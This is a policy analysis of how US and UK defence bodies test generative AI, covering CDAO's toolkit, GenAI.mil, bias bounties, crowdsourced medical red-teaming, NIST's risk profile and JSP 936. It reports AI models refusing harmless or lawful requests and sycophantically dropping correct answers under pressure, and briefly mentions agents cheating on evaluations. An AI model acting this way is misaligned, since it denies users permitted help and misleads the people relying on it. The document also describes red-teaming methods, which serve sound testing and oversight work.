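A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of the gaps, weighted by each one's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The assistant is overconfident in its "90%" answers, but its lower confidence ratings match its accuracy. An officer who knew this would double-check some of the "90%" answers too.

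Testers also need to know whether the model reports higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because a low calibration error does not show this. This assistant was right 720 times in all. If it had reported 72% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the officer could not have used those ratings to tell which answers to doubt.

Calibration tests can miss sycophancy entirely. The second assistant in the earlier comparison answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then abandoned 360 of those answers when the tester objected. If it claims 90% confidence throughout, its calibration error is zero on the plain questions and 36 points after the objections, when only 540 answers are still right. A team that tests calibration only on plain questions will find no error. If the assistant lowered its stated confidence to 54% after the objections,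 its error there would also be zero, even though it had still abandoned 360 correct answers.

Testers can calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, or they can prompt the model to state a number. The two figures may differ, and a vendor may not give customers access to the probabilities. Two teams could pass the same gate with different measurements, so a component that wants comparable results has to specify the method.

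### Tendency tests inside the recommended tools

The tools CDAO lists can test more than its questions cover. Several include tests that vary the situation and record how the model's behavior changes, but CDAO does not ask teams to run those tests.

| Tool | What it does | Tests that come close to dispositional testing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores multiple-choice answers in 57 academic subjects | None |
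| TrustLLM | Scores truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics | Sycophancy; refusal of harmless requests |
| DecodingTrust | Scores eight aspects of trustworthiness, including bias and privacy | Agreement with stereotypes under neutral and hostile instructions |
| Garak | Scans a model for weaknesses with large numbers of hostile prompts | Support for false claims |
| DeepEval | Lets developers write and repeat their own tests | Whatever the team writes |

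MMLU measures only accuracy. The strongest models now get nearly all of its answerable questions right, so it barely distinguishes the leading products.

TrustLLM is the most relevant to the behaviors in question. Its truthfulness tests check whether a model's answers shift toward an opinion the user has expressed. Its safety tests check whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. TrustLLM reports that some models were so cautious that they treated many harmless prompts as harmful. Such refusals are related to value conflicts but easier to judge, because everyone agrees that a model should help stop a frozen program. No civilian benchmark can settle whether a model should help match munitions to a target.

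DecodingTrust shows why the variation matters. It tests whether a model agrees with a stereotype, first under neutral instructions and then under instructions written to push it toward agreement. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so a team that ran only the neutral version would get a bias score without knowing how easily a user could change it.

Because each tool contains so many tests, two teams can both report using TrustLLM but have measured different things. One might run the sycophancy tests while the other runs only the privacy tests. TrustLLM's questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. A team using DeepEval can avoid that problem by writing new cases and keeping them private, but many of DeepEval's metrics use a second language model as the grader, which risks false alarms.

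### The toolkit's standing in 2026

CDAO still listed Version 1.0 of the toolkit among its resources in June 2026 and does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced it since. At the launch, CDAO had promised regular updates and planned to merge the contents into the web version of the older toolkit. Version 1.0 dates from December 2024, and language models have changed so much since then that it is a poor guide to current tools, though most of its questions are less dated than its lists.

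The generative AI toolkit is voluntary and remains available. The older Responsible AI Toolkit still has indirect force through the operational test manual. CDAO states on its *Responsible AI* page that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

The department's leaders have since changed direction. The responsible AI section of Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense One (2026) reported. In it, Hegseth objects to models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also directs CDAO to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for procurement, according to the passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

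That order concerns a behavior and is more forceful than anything in the toolkit. CDAO could meet it in two ways. It could write factual questions on politically sensitive subjects and count the right answers, which would be another accuracy metric. Or it could put each question in the words of a left-leaning user, a right-leaning user and a neutral one, and measure how much the answers change. The second design would be a dispositional test and would also detect considerable sycophancy. Either design would have trouble with questions that have no settled answer. One critic quoted by R Street Institute asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

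The strategy also puts pressure on CDAO to move fast. Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the department's leading AI projects and told it to report at least monthly after that, according to an official account carried by Air University. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The toolkit is voluntary, so the board has no need to waive it, but if a component turned the toolkit's gates into local rules, a project team that found them slow could ask the board to remove them.

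### GenAI.mil and what the public knows about its testing

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, is the largest test of CDAO's approach. It opened on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, which CDAO had selected for a workforce of 3 million, according to Google Cloud (2025). Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) described the launch as apparently one of the first mass deployments of a commercial generative AI tool across the Pentagon. According to Joint Base San Antonio, Hegseth told staff by email that the platform was available to all military personnel, civilians and contractors.

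Public statements about the platform's safety were mostly about protecting data. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the tools are certified for controlled unclassified information and for Impact Level 5, a security standard for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Certification gives a commander good reason to trust the platform with a personnel file, but it doesn't measure whether the model will summarize the file accurately.

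Google addressed one behavior, hallucination. It described a product that combines retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, with checks against Google Search, and claimed that the search connection "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Retrieval tends to help with factual questions, but the launch statement included no rate, test set or comparison, and it did not cover what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. DefenseScoop found details of the implementation "sparse". Neither CDAO nor Google appears to have published an evaluation of how the models behaved before they went onto the platform, so it is unclear whether anyone applied the toolkit's gates to them. The Pentagon may have run such tests and kept the results private.

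Federated testing is also a poor fit for GenAI.mil. It makes some sense when each component chooses its own tool, but GenAI.mil is run by one office that provides the same model to everyone. If testing is left to the components, they will either duplicate a lot of work or, more likely, each assume that another has done it. A central test of general tendencies, such as how often the model gives way to users, would be needed only once for each version, and components could then concentrate on their own tasks and documents.

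New versions also arrive quickly. The Pentagon added two more Gemini models in April 2026 (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). An update can make a model both more accurate and more sycophantic, so testers can't assume that results from the old version still hold. Dispositional tests suit this situation fairly well because a team can save its prompts and objections and rerun them on each new model in a few hours.

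CDAO advises the department on how to test AI, but it also picked the first model for the platform, and Hegseth expects it to show that deployment is fast. An independent check would therefore be valuable, even if CDAO's staff did careful work. However, the operational test office has no AI-specific procedures for generative models.

### The common framework that Congress ordered

Some outside analysts have argued for making behavioral tests a formal part of defense testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon build AI safety benchmarks into its test process, drawing on CDAO's toolkit. It lists finding "unintended or high-risk model behaviors before deployment" among the benefits. The proposal would keep much of CDAO's content but remove the freedom to choose which parts to use.

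Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a cross-functional team to assess and oversee AI models. CDAO leads the team, which has until June 2027 to develop a common assessment framework for the department. The framework must include standards for performance, testing, security and adherence to ethical principles.

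The law is a firmer basis for testing than the toolkit. It calls for one framework across the department, so that the Army and the Marine Corps could compare results for the same model. The Barrier Removal Board also can't waive the duty to create the framework, because that duty is statutory. The board might still be able to waive particular tests if the team puts them in departmental guidance and the statute doesn't require them.

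Those broad headings leave the team to decide whether to test tendencies. A performance standard could require only accuracy scores, or it could require testers to report accuracy before and after a user objects. The second option would take little extra work, since testers could use the same questions and answer key for both measurements.

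## Crowdsourced red-teaming and bias bounties at the Pentagon

In 2024, CDAO also sponsored crowdsourced red-teaming exercises, in which large groups of people tried to make chatbots fail and reported what they found. Participants in this kind of testing often have no connection to the developer.

A bounty adds prize money to crowdsourced red-teaming. The Pentagon has paid outside hackers to find security holes since 2016, and CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon* page describes a bug bounty as a "time-boxed assessment" with cash rewards for reported vulnerabilities. A bias bounty works the same way but pays for examples of a model treating some groups worse than others. These examples are harder to judge than security holes because reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is biased, while it is usually clear whether a security hole lets an intruder in.

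### The 2024 bias bounty

CDAO opened its first bias bounty on January 29, 2024, and scheduled it to run for a month. The aim was to find "unknown areas of risk" in language models, starting with open source chatbots, according to the office's announcement, *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). Anyone could enter, even without knowing how to code. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest and judged the entries. The Pentagon offered $24,000 in prize money for examples of bias involving legally protected groups, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

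The winner, a security researcher, described the contest in detail in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Entrants typed prompts for imaginary but plausible defense tasks into a chat window and pressed a button to report a biased answer. Bugcrowd's staff checked the reports, and ConductorAI scored them against a rubric. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the paid round, where the top three took most of the money.

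The winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and regularly preferred business proposals from companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. For a fictional medical research project, it tended to choose young men, even though it was instructed to pick a diverse group.

Judges rejected many of the winner's reports for reasons that had little to do with the model. They rejected some because the chatbot hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", including answers that called women likely to be caretakers in the home. They rejected others without explanation after the client saw no bias in them. ConductorAI also changed some rules between the two rounds to steer entrants toward the findings it wanted. Some confusion was understandable because nobody had run such a contest for the Pentagon before. Still, the number of failures counted depends partly on how strict the judges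 were, as well as on how the model behaved.

One rejected report is especially relevant to defense testing. The winner asked which policies the Pentagon would have to change if abortion law changed. The model refused, saying the request went against its programming rules. The judges marked the report "Not Applicable" because they did not count a refusal as bias. However, the task was lawful staff work, so the refusal was probably a value conflict. The contest uncovered this conflict by accident, and its rules gave no one a reason to look for others.

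By the end, the winner's method resembled dispositional testing. The winner held most of a prompt constant, changed one element and ran it again. In one test, the model chose the same three of five candidates ten times in a row. This shows consistency, which in some chatbots results from settings that allow little randomness. If the tester swaps the candidates' sex or names and the model's choices change accordingly, that is evidence of bias.

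In the announcement, CDAO said that the Pentagon "may consider" the results as a basis for research and policy. Craig Martell, who then headed the office, said they "could powerfully impact" the department's future AI policies and adoption. CDAO's *News / Media* page lists the launch but no release about the results in the following four months. The winner alone submitted 150 findings, but the office does not appear to have published the number of valid findings, the number of entrants or the model's name.

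It is also unclear whether the second bounty took place. CDAO had promised that it would "soon follow", with BiasBounty.AI as a partner. The office later referred to an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, which could be the second bounty or the first with an imprecise date.

Shortly before the first bounty opened, Congress gave CDAO 180 days to develop a bug bounty program for the generative models that the Pentagon was bringing into its operations. The requirement is in Section 1542 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). Under the section, CDAO "shall develop" the program, subject to funding, but "may carry out" the program, and nothing in the section requires the Pentagon to use the program before adopting a model. CDAO could therefore have met the duty with a plan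 that it never used. The section also requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure, where appropriate, that contracts allow for participation in the program, which would help if a vendor's usual terms forbade this kind of testing. The 2024 contest tested the idea on an open source chatbot and imaginary tasks, but there is no public sign of a standing program for the models the Pentagon actually uses.

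### The military medicine pilot

CDAO's next exercise was larger and more realistic. CDAO held it under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program, with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health-record systems. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, conducted the exercise. CDAO announced the results on January 2, 2025, in a release that OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces.

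| | Bias bounty | Medical pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of the public, with 35 places in the paid round | More than 200, including clinicians and healthcare analysts |
| Models | One open source chatbot | Three popular models, unnamed |
| Tasks | Imaginary defense tasks | Summarizing clinical notes; answering medical questions |
| Findings | No total published | More than 800 |
| Prize money | $24,000 | None announced |

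The participants were volunteers from the military health system. They wrote prompts based on their own work, such as requests to summarize a patient's record or give clinical advice, and used fictional cases to protect real patients. This design is better than an open contest for finding behavioral risks, because a nurse is more likely than a hacker to notice that a summary omits an allergy.

The Pentagon published little beyond the totals. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias that could affect military healthcare, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). When asked which models the participants had used, the spokesperson said the organizers had masked the names "to prevent bias". That is a good reason to hide the names during an exercise but not after it. CDAO also did not say how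 many findings each model produced, how serious they were or how many prompts the participants wrote. A military hospital choosing a chatbot could not use the public results to decide which of the three models to avoid.

A smaller civilian exercise gives a better idea of what such findings look like. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper et al., 2025) describes a workshop where 46 people, in groups that each included a clinician, spent about two hours testing four models. They reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. The organizers attributed six to hallucination and four to sycophancy.

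Sorting failures into categories took judgment there too. One participant gave a model the same scan of a curved spine twice, labeled the copies "before" and "after" surgery, and asked what the surgeon had done. The model replied that the spine was now much straighter. The organizers classed this as a failure to interpret an image, but it could equally be sycophancy, since the model agreed with the user's suggestion that the operation had worked.

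### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Red-teaming is good at finding rare failures. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 ordinary prompts, a tester who checks 1,000 prompts at random has an 82% chance of never seeing it, but a clinician who suspects the weakness could find it in an afternoon. Rare mistakes matter at the Pentagon because more than 1 million people there were using AI by March 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Surpasses 1 Million AI Users, Prepares New Model Rollouts* (2026). If each sent one ordinary prompt a day, the mistake would occur about 200 times a day.

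The number of failures a red team finds does not show how often a model fails. The medical pilot's 800 findings would mean a 20% failure rate if the participants had written 4,000 prompts, and 2% if they had written 40,000. Even with the number of prompts, the rate would only describe use by people who were trying to cause failures, and ordinary users ask different things.

This can reverse a comparison between models. The table below gives invented figures for two medical chatbots. "Hard" cases are those red-teamers seek out, such as a patient whose symptoms suggest the wrong disease. They make up 80% of the red team's prompts but only 2% of everyday prompts.

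| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on hard cases | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate on routine cases | 0.5% | 2% |
| Failures in 1,000 red-team prompts | 161 | 84 |
| Failures in 10,000 everyday prompts | 89 | 216 |

Chatbot A looks almost twice as bad in the exercise but fails less than half as often in everyday use. A hospital might still prefer B if the failures that kill patients happen on hard cases. The hospital needs the first two rows of the table to make that choice, and a list of failures provides neither.

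Dispositional testing also aims to measure what those two rows describe. A red team can suggest which conditions to test, but testers then have to write new cases that meet those conditions, run them all, and record the good answers along with the bad. The civilian workshop did not do this. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on recording failures and so could not estimate how common harmful answers were.

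The prompts were rerun two to four months later. Of 37 attempts to reproduce a failure on the model where a participant had found it, 27 (73%) succeeded. Most of the failures were therefore repeatable, but 73% is not the models' failure rate, because every prompt had already caused a failure once.

### What became of the findings

CDAO said in its release that the medical pilot would lead to benchmark datasets for judging "future vendors and tools", and that the findings would help shape Pentagon policy on generative AI. Matthew Johnson, who led the work for CDAO, described the pilot as a way to generate "a mass of testing data" for systems the Pentagon might field later. The office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises.

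In principle, this is a good answer to the objection about rates, because a benchmark tests every model on the same cases, so testers can calculate a failure rate and compare vendors. Testers could fairly easily have turned the bounty winner's findings into a benchmark. For example, they could write 500 rosters of candidates for officer training and run each twice, changing only whether one candidate is pregnant. If the model picks that candidate 300 times in one version and 210 times in the other, the difference between the 60% and 42% selection rates is a measure of bias.

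A benchmark made only from old failures would be less fair, because it would favor models that the red team had not tested. At the civilian workshop, the organizers reran 17 failures that participants had found on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 12 recurred. When they gave GPT-4o 14 prompts that had made other models fail, it repeated the failure in only 4 cases. The numbers are small, but GPT-4o would have looked much safer on a benchmark built from other models' failures than on one built from its own. CDAO would need to add new cases, including some that the original models handled well. It would also need a pass mark, and it has not published the "performance expectations" that vendors are supposed to meet.

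There is no public evidence that the findings affected procurement. CDAO does not appear to have released the datasets or the playbook, though it may use them internally. Keeping the medical prompts private also makes it easier to keep them out of a model's training data. In its 2025 proposal for defense benchmarks, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Pentagon "currently lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", so if the datasets existed by then, they had not become a general standard. The Federation wanted red-teaming to take place before the Pentagon awarded a contract, when a bad result could still lose a vendor the sale.

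Bugcrowd now sells private bias assessments to companies and government agencies, which is the clearest commercial result of the bias bounty. It pays its hackers more for findings with greater impact. The assessments may well help individual buyers, but because they are private, other military users have no figure to compare.

It is unclear whether the crowdsourced program was still running in 2026. No CDAO announcement of a further exercise is easy to find. CDAO's *AI Assurance* page, where the program would likely appear, contained only "Coming Soon" in May and August 2026. The office was reorganizing, so the empty page does not prove that the work stopped. CDAO's priorities had changed, however. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO's Andrew Mapes described a team refocused on carrying out Hegseth's AI strategy and its seven "pace-setting projects", one of which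 is GenAI.mil.

Section 1544 of the fiscal 2024 act also provides a stronger way to use such findings. It required the Secretary of Defense, acting through CDAO, to set up a process for checking the department's AI against a test framework that CDAO chooses. The process must include clear criteria and repairs for any technology that fails. If the department can't repair a technology, it must stop using it until it finds a fix. The section does not name bias rates or any other behavioral measure as a criterion, but CDAO could add one. A vendor whose model failed it would then have to fix the model or lose the Pentagon as a user.

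## NIST's Generative AI Profile as a list of risks for defense testers

Before a program can set a criterion for a model's behavior, someone has to decide which behaviors to test, and the Pentagon's testers have borrowed a civilian list for that purpose. The developmental test guidebook refers readers to this list, a profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. The profile supplements NIST's general framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and has the same main title.

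The general framework covers any kind of AI in any sector, and a profile adapts it to one setting or technology. Using either is voluntary. NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI and kept it available after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Pentagon's CDAO also drew on NIST's work, basing its Responsible AI Toolkit partly on NIST's general framework. The generative AI version of the toolkit was developed from that original.

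### Twelve risks and four behaviors

| Risk | What NIST means by it | Behavior it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Hallucination; part of sycophancy |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice to commit crimes or self-harm | None |
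| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | None |
| Environmental impacts | Energy used to train and run models | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unequal treatment of groups; overly uniform outputs | Bias |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who trust a system too much or too little | Some effects of sycophancy |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale | Hallucination, once it spreads |
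| Information security | Easier cyberattacks; attacks on the model | None |
| Intellectual property | Copied works; exposed trade secrets | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child abuse material, nonconsensual intimate images | None |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from suppliers | None directly |

NIST's Generative AI Profile covers hallucination well. It prefers the word "confabulation", noting an objection that "hallucination" attributes human traits to machines. Its definition is broader than the one in the Pentagon's operational test manual, and clearly includes false answers to questions asked without a source document and outputs that contradict the model's earlier output in the same conversation.

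The profile does not use the word "sycophancy", but it counts self-contradiction as confabulation. That definition covers an assistant that gives a bridge's limit as 40 tons and then endorses a 60-ton crossing. It would also cover an assistant that drops a wrong answer when an officer corrects it, so testers would have to separate good reversals from bad ones themselves. It does not cover an assistant that praises a colonel's weak plan without stating anything false.

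NIST probably left sycophancy off the list because it mostly sorted risks by the harm that results. Sycophancy causes several harms, including false content and misplaced trust, so it has no obvious place of its own. NIST also restricted the list to risks with empirical evidence behind them, but that does not explain the omission, since TrustLLM, one of the tools CDAO recommends, already included sycophancy tests in early 2024.

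Value conflicts fit the list even less well, because NIST treats refusals as a safeguard. It suggests that organizations write criteria for the queries a system should refuse (GV-3.2-003) and check that it can "properly handle" queries that could lead to illegal or malicious uses, including weapons creation (MS-2.6-006). A model that refused to match munitions to a lawful target might pass that check. A defense team could define proper handling to include answering lawful military requests, but NIST does not suggest measuring how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

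### How the suggested actions work

NIST groups its suggested actions under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context of use, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what an organization does about the risks it finds. Each action has a code and tags for the risks it addresses. NIST calls the actions suggestions, although they are worded like orders, and tells organizations to choose the ones that apply.

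Action MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third suggestion under measure 2.5, on showing that a system is valid and reliable. It begins "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs", where "GAI" means generative AI. NIST tags it with confabulation and wants the checks done both before deployment and during use.

Suppose a team applies this to an assistant that searches military regulations. The team collects 500 citations and checks whether each cited document exists and supports the claim. If 10 documents don't exist and 40 exist but don't support the claim, the failure rate is 10%. NIST does not specify how many citations to check, which questions to ask or what failure rate is acceptable.

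The team could turn this into a dispositional test by repeating the questions with a user who insists on a source for every statement. If the failure rate rose to 25%, the team would have found that the model tends to invent support under pressure. The action allows this second round but doesn't require it.

NIST tagged 18 of the 212 actions with confabulation and about 70 with information integrity. Many of the latter concern watermarks and other ways to trace where content came from. The balance reflects the public working group NIST consulted, which concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. A staff officer who receives a false summary from an AI assistant already knows where it came from, so provenance tools would not help much.

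NIST's suggested actions on bias come closest to dispositional testing. NIST recommends red-teaming with counterfactual prompts, in which testers change one detail to see whether the output changes (MS-2.11-002), and lists a benchmark of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It does not suggest varying the user's stated opinion in the same way.

NIST warns that a model can score well on an exam written for humans without being reliable in the exam's subject, and that small changes in a prompt can widen the gap between benchmark results and real use. One of its suggested actions is to evaluate systems in realistic scenarios to observe behavior that controlled tests might miss (MS-4.2-002). Defense testers already do something similar in operational testing.

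### From a list of risks to a test plan

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) worked out how testers could derive tests from a list of risks like NIST's. They did the work for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, in support of the Pentagon's developmental testing office. Their fictional case is an assistant for intelligence analysts that retrieves passages from a document collection and uses a language model to write answers from them. The public slides change the setting to business intelligence, so the analyst tracks competitors instead of an enemy.

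The analysts combined NIST's profile, a MITRE risk protocol and a study of real AI incidents with Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. STPA suits behavioral risks because it covers harm that can arise even when every component works as designed. The analysts drew the assistant's use as a chain in which a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts on it, and harm may follow. They then placed hazards and safeguards along the chain and reduced them to six scenarios.

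| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | Scores for answers and retrieval; user tests |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red-teaming; benchmarks |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests with trust measures |
| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | User tests of overrides and fallbacks |
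| A user engages in unauthorized use | Low | Moderate | Red-teaming |
| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red-teaming; benchmarks |

The ratings apply only to the fictional assistant. In the method, AI specialists estimate how likely each scenario is by answering questions such as whether the documents contradict each other. Users and mission experts then judge how much damage each scenario would do, and this is the step that brings in military harms. Testers use the two ratings together to decide where to spend their time.

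Testers can work at four levels: the language model alone, the retrieval and generation components, the assembled assistant, and the assistant with its user. The first two require more access to the technology. A team without access to the internals of a vendor's product can still question the finished assistant and watch analysts use it.

The plan addresses undetected poor output with accuracy-style scores at several of these levels. Answer correctness compares an answer with one that experts wrote. Context recall measures how much of the necessary material the retrieval software found, and faithfulness measures how much of the answer the retrieved passages support. If a summary of twelve patrol reports makes 20 claims and invents one of them, a mortar position, its faithfulness is 95%, but a commander might act on the invented claim. A perfectly faithful answer can also be wrong if the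 retrieved document is outdated.

Charnetzki and Pomales reported three difficulties. Even experts found it slow and hard to list hazards from a blank page, so the team built a reusable model of how such assistants work. The team settled on six scenarios with discussion questions because long lists overwhelmed program managers and users. They also found that existing risk taxonomies often define hazards in ways that don't lead to tests, especially when testers have limited access to a model, so they offered several test approaches for different levels of access. Much of NIST's profile has this last problem. For example, "confabulation" is a useful heading, but a tester still has to choose the task, conditions and scoring.

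The method doesn't adequately test for sycophancy. In the scenario about correcting poor output, testers check whether users can override or fix the assistant's answers. A sycophantic assistant would do very well on that test because it accepts every correction. The scenario about overreliance doesn't quite cover the problem either, since the officer at the bridge trusts the assistant too little and persuades it to agree. Testers could check for sycophancy by having some users "correct" answers that are already right.

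A refusal would probably show up as a low score for answer relevance. But testers who looked only at the average score might mistake a consistent refusal to discuss weapons for a few poor answers. The slides contain no test results, so it is unclear how well the method works on a real system. The team planned further pilots.

### How well the profile fits defense work

NIST's list is a reasonable starting point for a defense team that has no risk list of its own. It gives contracting officers terms that vendors may already use with civilian customers. It also provides more ideas for testing hallucination and bias than the operational test manual does.

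The profile covers military harms less well. NIST wrote mainly about risks to the public, to information and to organizations, so the list includes intellectual property but has no entry for a strike on the wrong building or unintended escalation. The profile also treats help with cyberattacks as a danger, although some military units have a lawful need for such help. NIST recommends involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004), but leaves them to decide what their work should involve.

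The profile doesn't contain numerical thresholds. NIST suggests that organizations set their own minimum thresholds and use them when deciding whether to deploy a system (GV-1.3-002). This is sensible for a document that serves hospitals and banks as well as armies. A 2% rate of invented citations might be tolerable in a first search of the literature but not in advice on which ammunition is safe to store together. Since CDAO also leaves most standards to project teams, a team could follow both sets of advice and still have no external threshold to meet.

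### The framework under revision

In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST revise the general framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The recommendation did not mention the Generative AI Profile. If NIST extends the deletions to the profile, the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts are the most likely to be removed. NIST would probably keep the entry on confabulation, because any user has reason to care whether a model's statements are true.

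The 2024 profile seems to be the current version, although NIST is revising the framework it supplements. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, which includes news from April 2026, still lists the profile and gives no notice of its withdrawal. NIST has been slow to finish the revision. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in a briefing on March 27. NIST describes it as "in progress" and does not appear to have published it. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. A defense profile would be possible under the same system and could add the missing military harms.

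NIST has put more work into measurement methods. It released draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and the briefing also listed publications on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring after deployment. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads a national security testing task force whose members include the Department of War and the National Security Agency. The center's national security evaluations focus on what models can do in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. Some of its other work comes closer to measuring tendencies, including research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations and a study of Chinese models that repeat Communist Party narratives.

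A pilot that NIST (2025) reported in November may be more useful for finding sycophancy. NIST combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and collected both experts' judgments of the outputs and users' perceptions. If users rate an assistant's answers much more highly than experts do, sycophancy is one possible reason.

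## The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936

JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's single directive for every kind of AI it develops or uses, including large language models. Version 1.1 of Part 1 dates from November 2024. A month later, the Pentagon's test office excluded these models from its operational test manual while it waited for better test methods. JSP 936 can cover them now because its duties are general enough to apply without those methods.

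The ministry doubted that any definition of AI would last. It called its own diagram of typical techniques "deliberately vague and incomplete" and argued that trying to list them all could exclude future developments (paragraph 5). The diagram includes reinforcement learning, which the American manual also leaves out. The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It explained in the cover note that compliance depends on how a system does its work, not on what the work is, so the same idea could pass or fail depending on choices its developers make during development.

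JSP 936 applies to both a bomb-disposal robot and a payroll chatbot, which need different evidence. The ministry therefore makes assurance proportionate to the risk from incorrect outputs, and it prohibits teams from using AI where the difficulty of assuring a system creates too much risk (paragraph 206). Because the directive is so general, it contains little detail about any one technology. Part 1 does not use the words "hallucination" or "sycophancy", and its only direct warning about how language models behave is a sentence on credible but incorrect outputs.

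### Which language models are in scope

Paragraph 11 gives examples of what is in and out of scope. Language models in human resources applications are in scope, and so are decision-support tools, such as those that develop courses of action or plan logistics. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low".

The exclusion therefore depends on how someone uses the tool. The directive does not cover an officer who asks Copilot to edit a canteen notice, but it probably covers one who asks it to summarise twelve patrol reports before an attack, because a wrong summary could get people killed. Paragraph 11 does not assign that judgment to anyone, so it may fall to the officer, who is short of time. The paragraph applies particularly to items that meet "a specific Defence need", and a team could argue that a general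 assistant for the whole workforce does not meet one.

For excluded tools, a footnote makes users responsible for checking the output. That still seems to be the practice. Citing a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Users can catch a hallucination in a claim that is easy to look up, such as a regulation number. They are less likely to notice that a summary has left something out, because they have nothing to look up.

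These checks will matter more as use grows. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders encouraged everyone to use AI and to "move away from scepticism and occasional use". They presumably meant scepticism about the technology, not about particular answers. But people who use a tool all day tend to check it less, and the footnote offers no protection besides these checks.

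### Duties for a pay assistant

JSP 936 covers human resources applications, so it would apply if the British Army bought an assistant, built on a commercial language model, to answer soldiers' questions about pay, leave and housing allowances.

| Duty | Paragraph | Verb | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define performance targets and demonstrate them | 76 | must | A share of answers that match the regulations |
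| Define and demonstrate responses to expected inputs outside the design | 78 | must | What it does when a soldier asks for legal advice |
| Analyze hazards that the AI introduces | 141 | must | Invented allowances, outdated rules |
| Test across the operational design domain, including edge cases | 170 | must | Unusual families and postings |
| Demonstrate safe behavior outside that domain | 171 and 209 | must | No harmful advice on other subjects |
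| Test existing and new behavior after an update | 172 | must | The same questions for each new version |
| Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient | 173 | should | The share of pay rules that the tests cover |
| Monitor performance in use | 180 | must | Regular samples of real answers |
| Have an expert check output behind important or risky decisions | 180 | should | A pay specialist's review |

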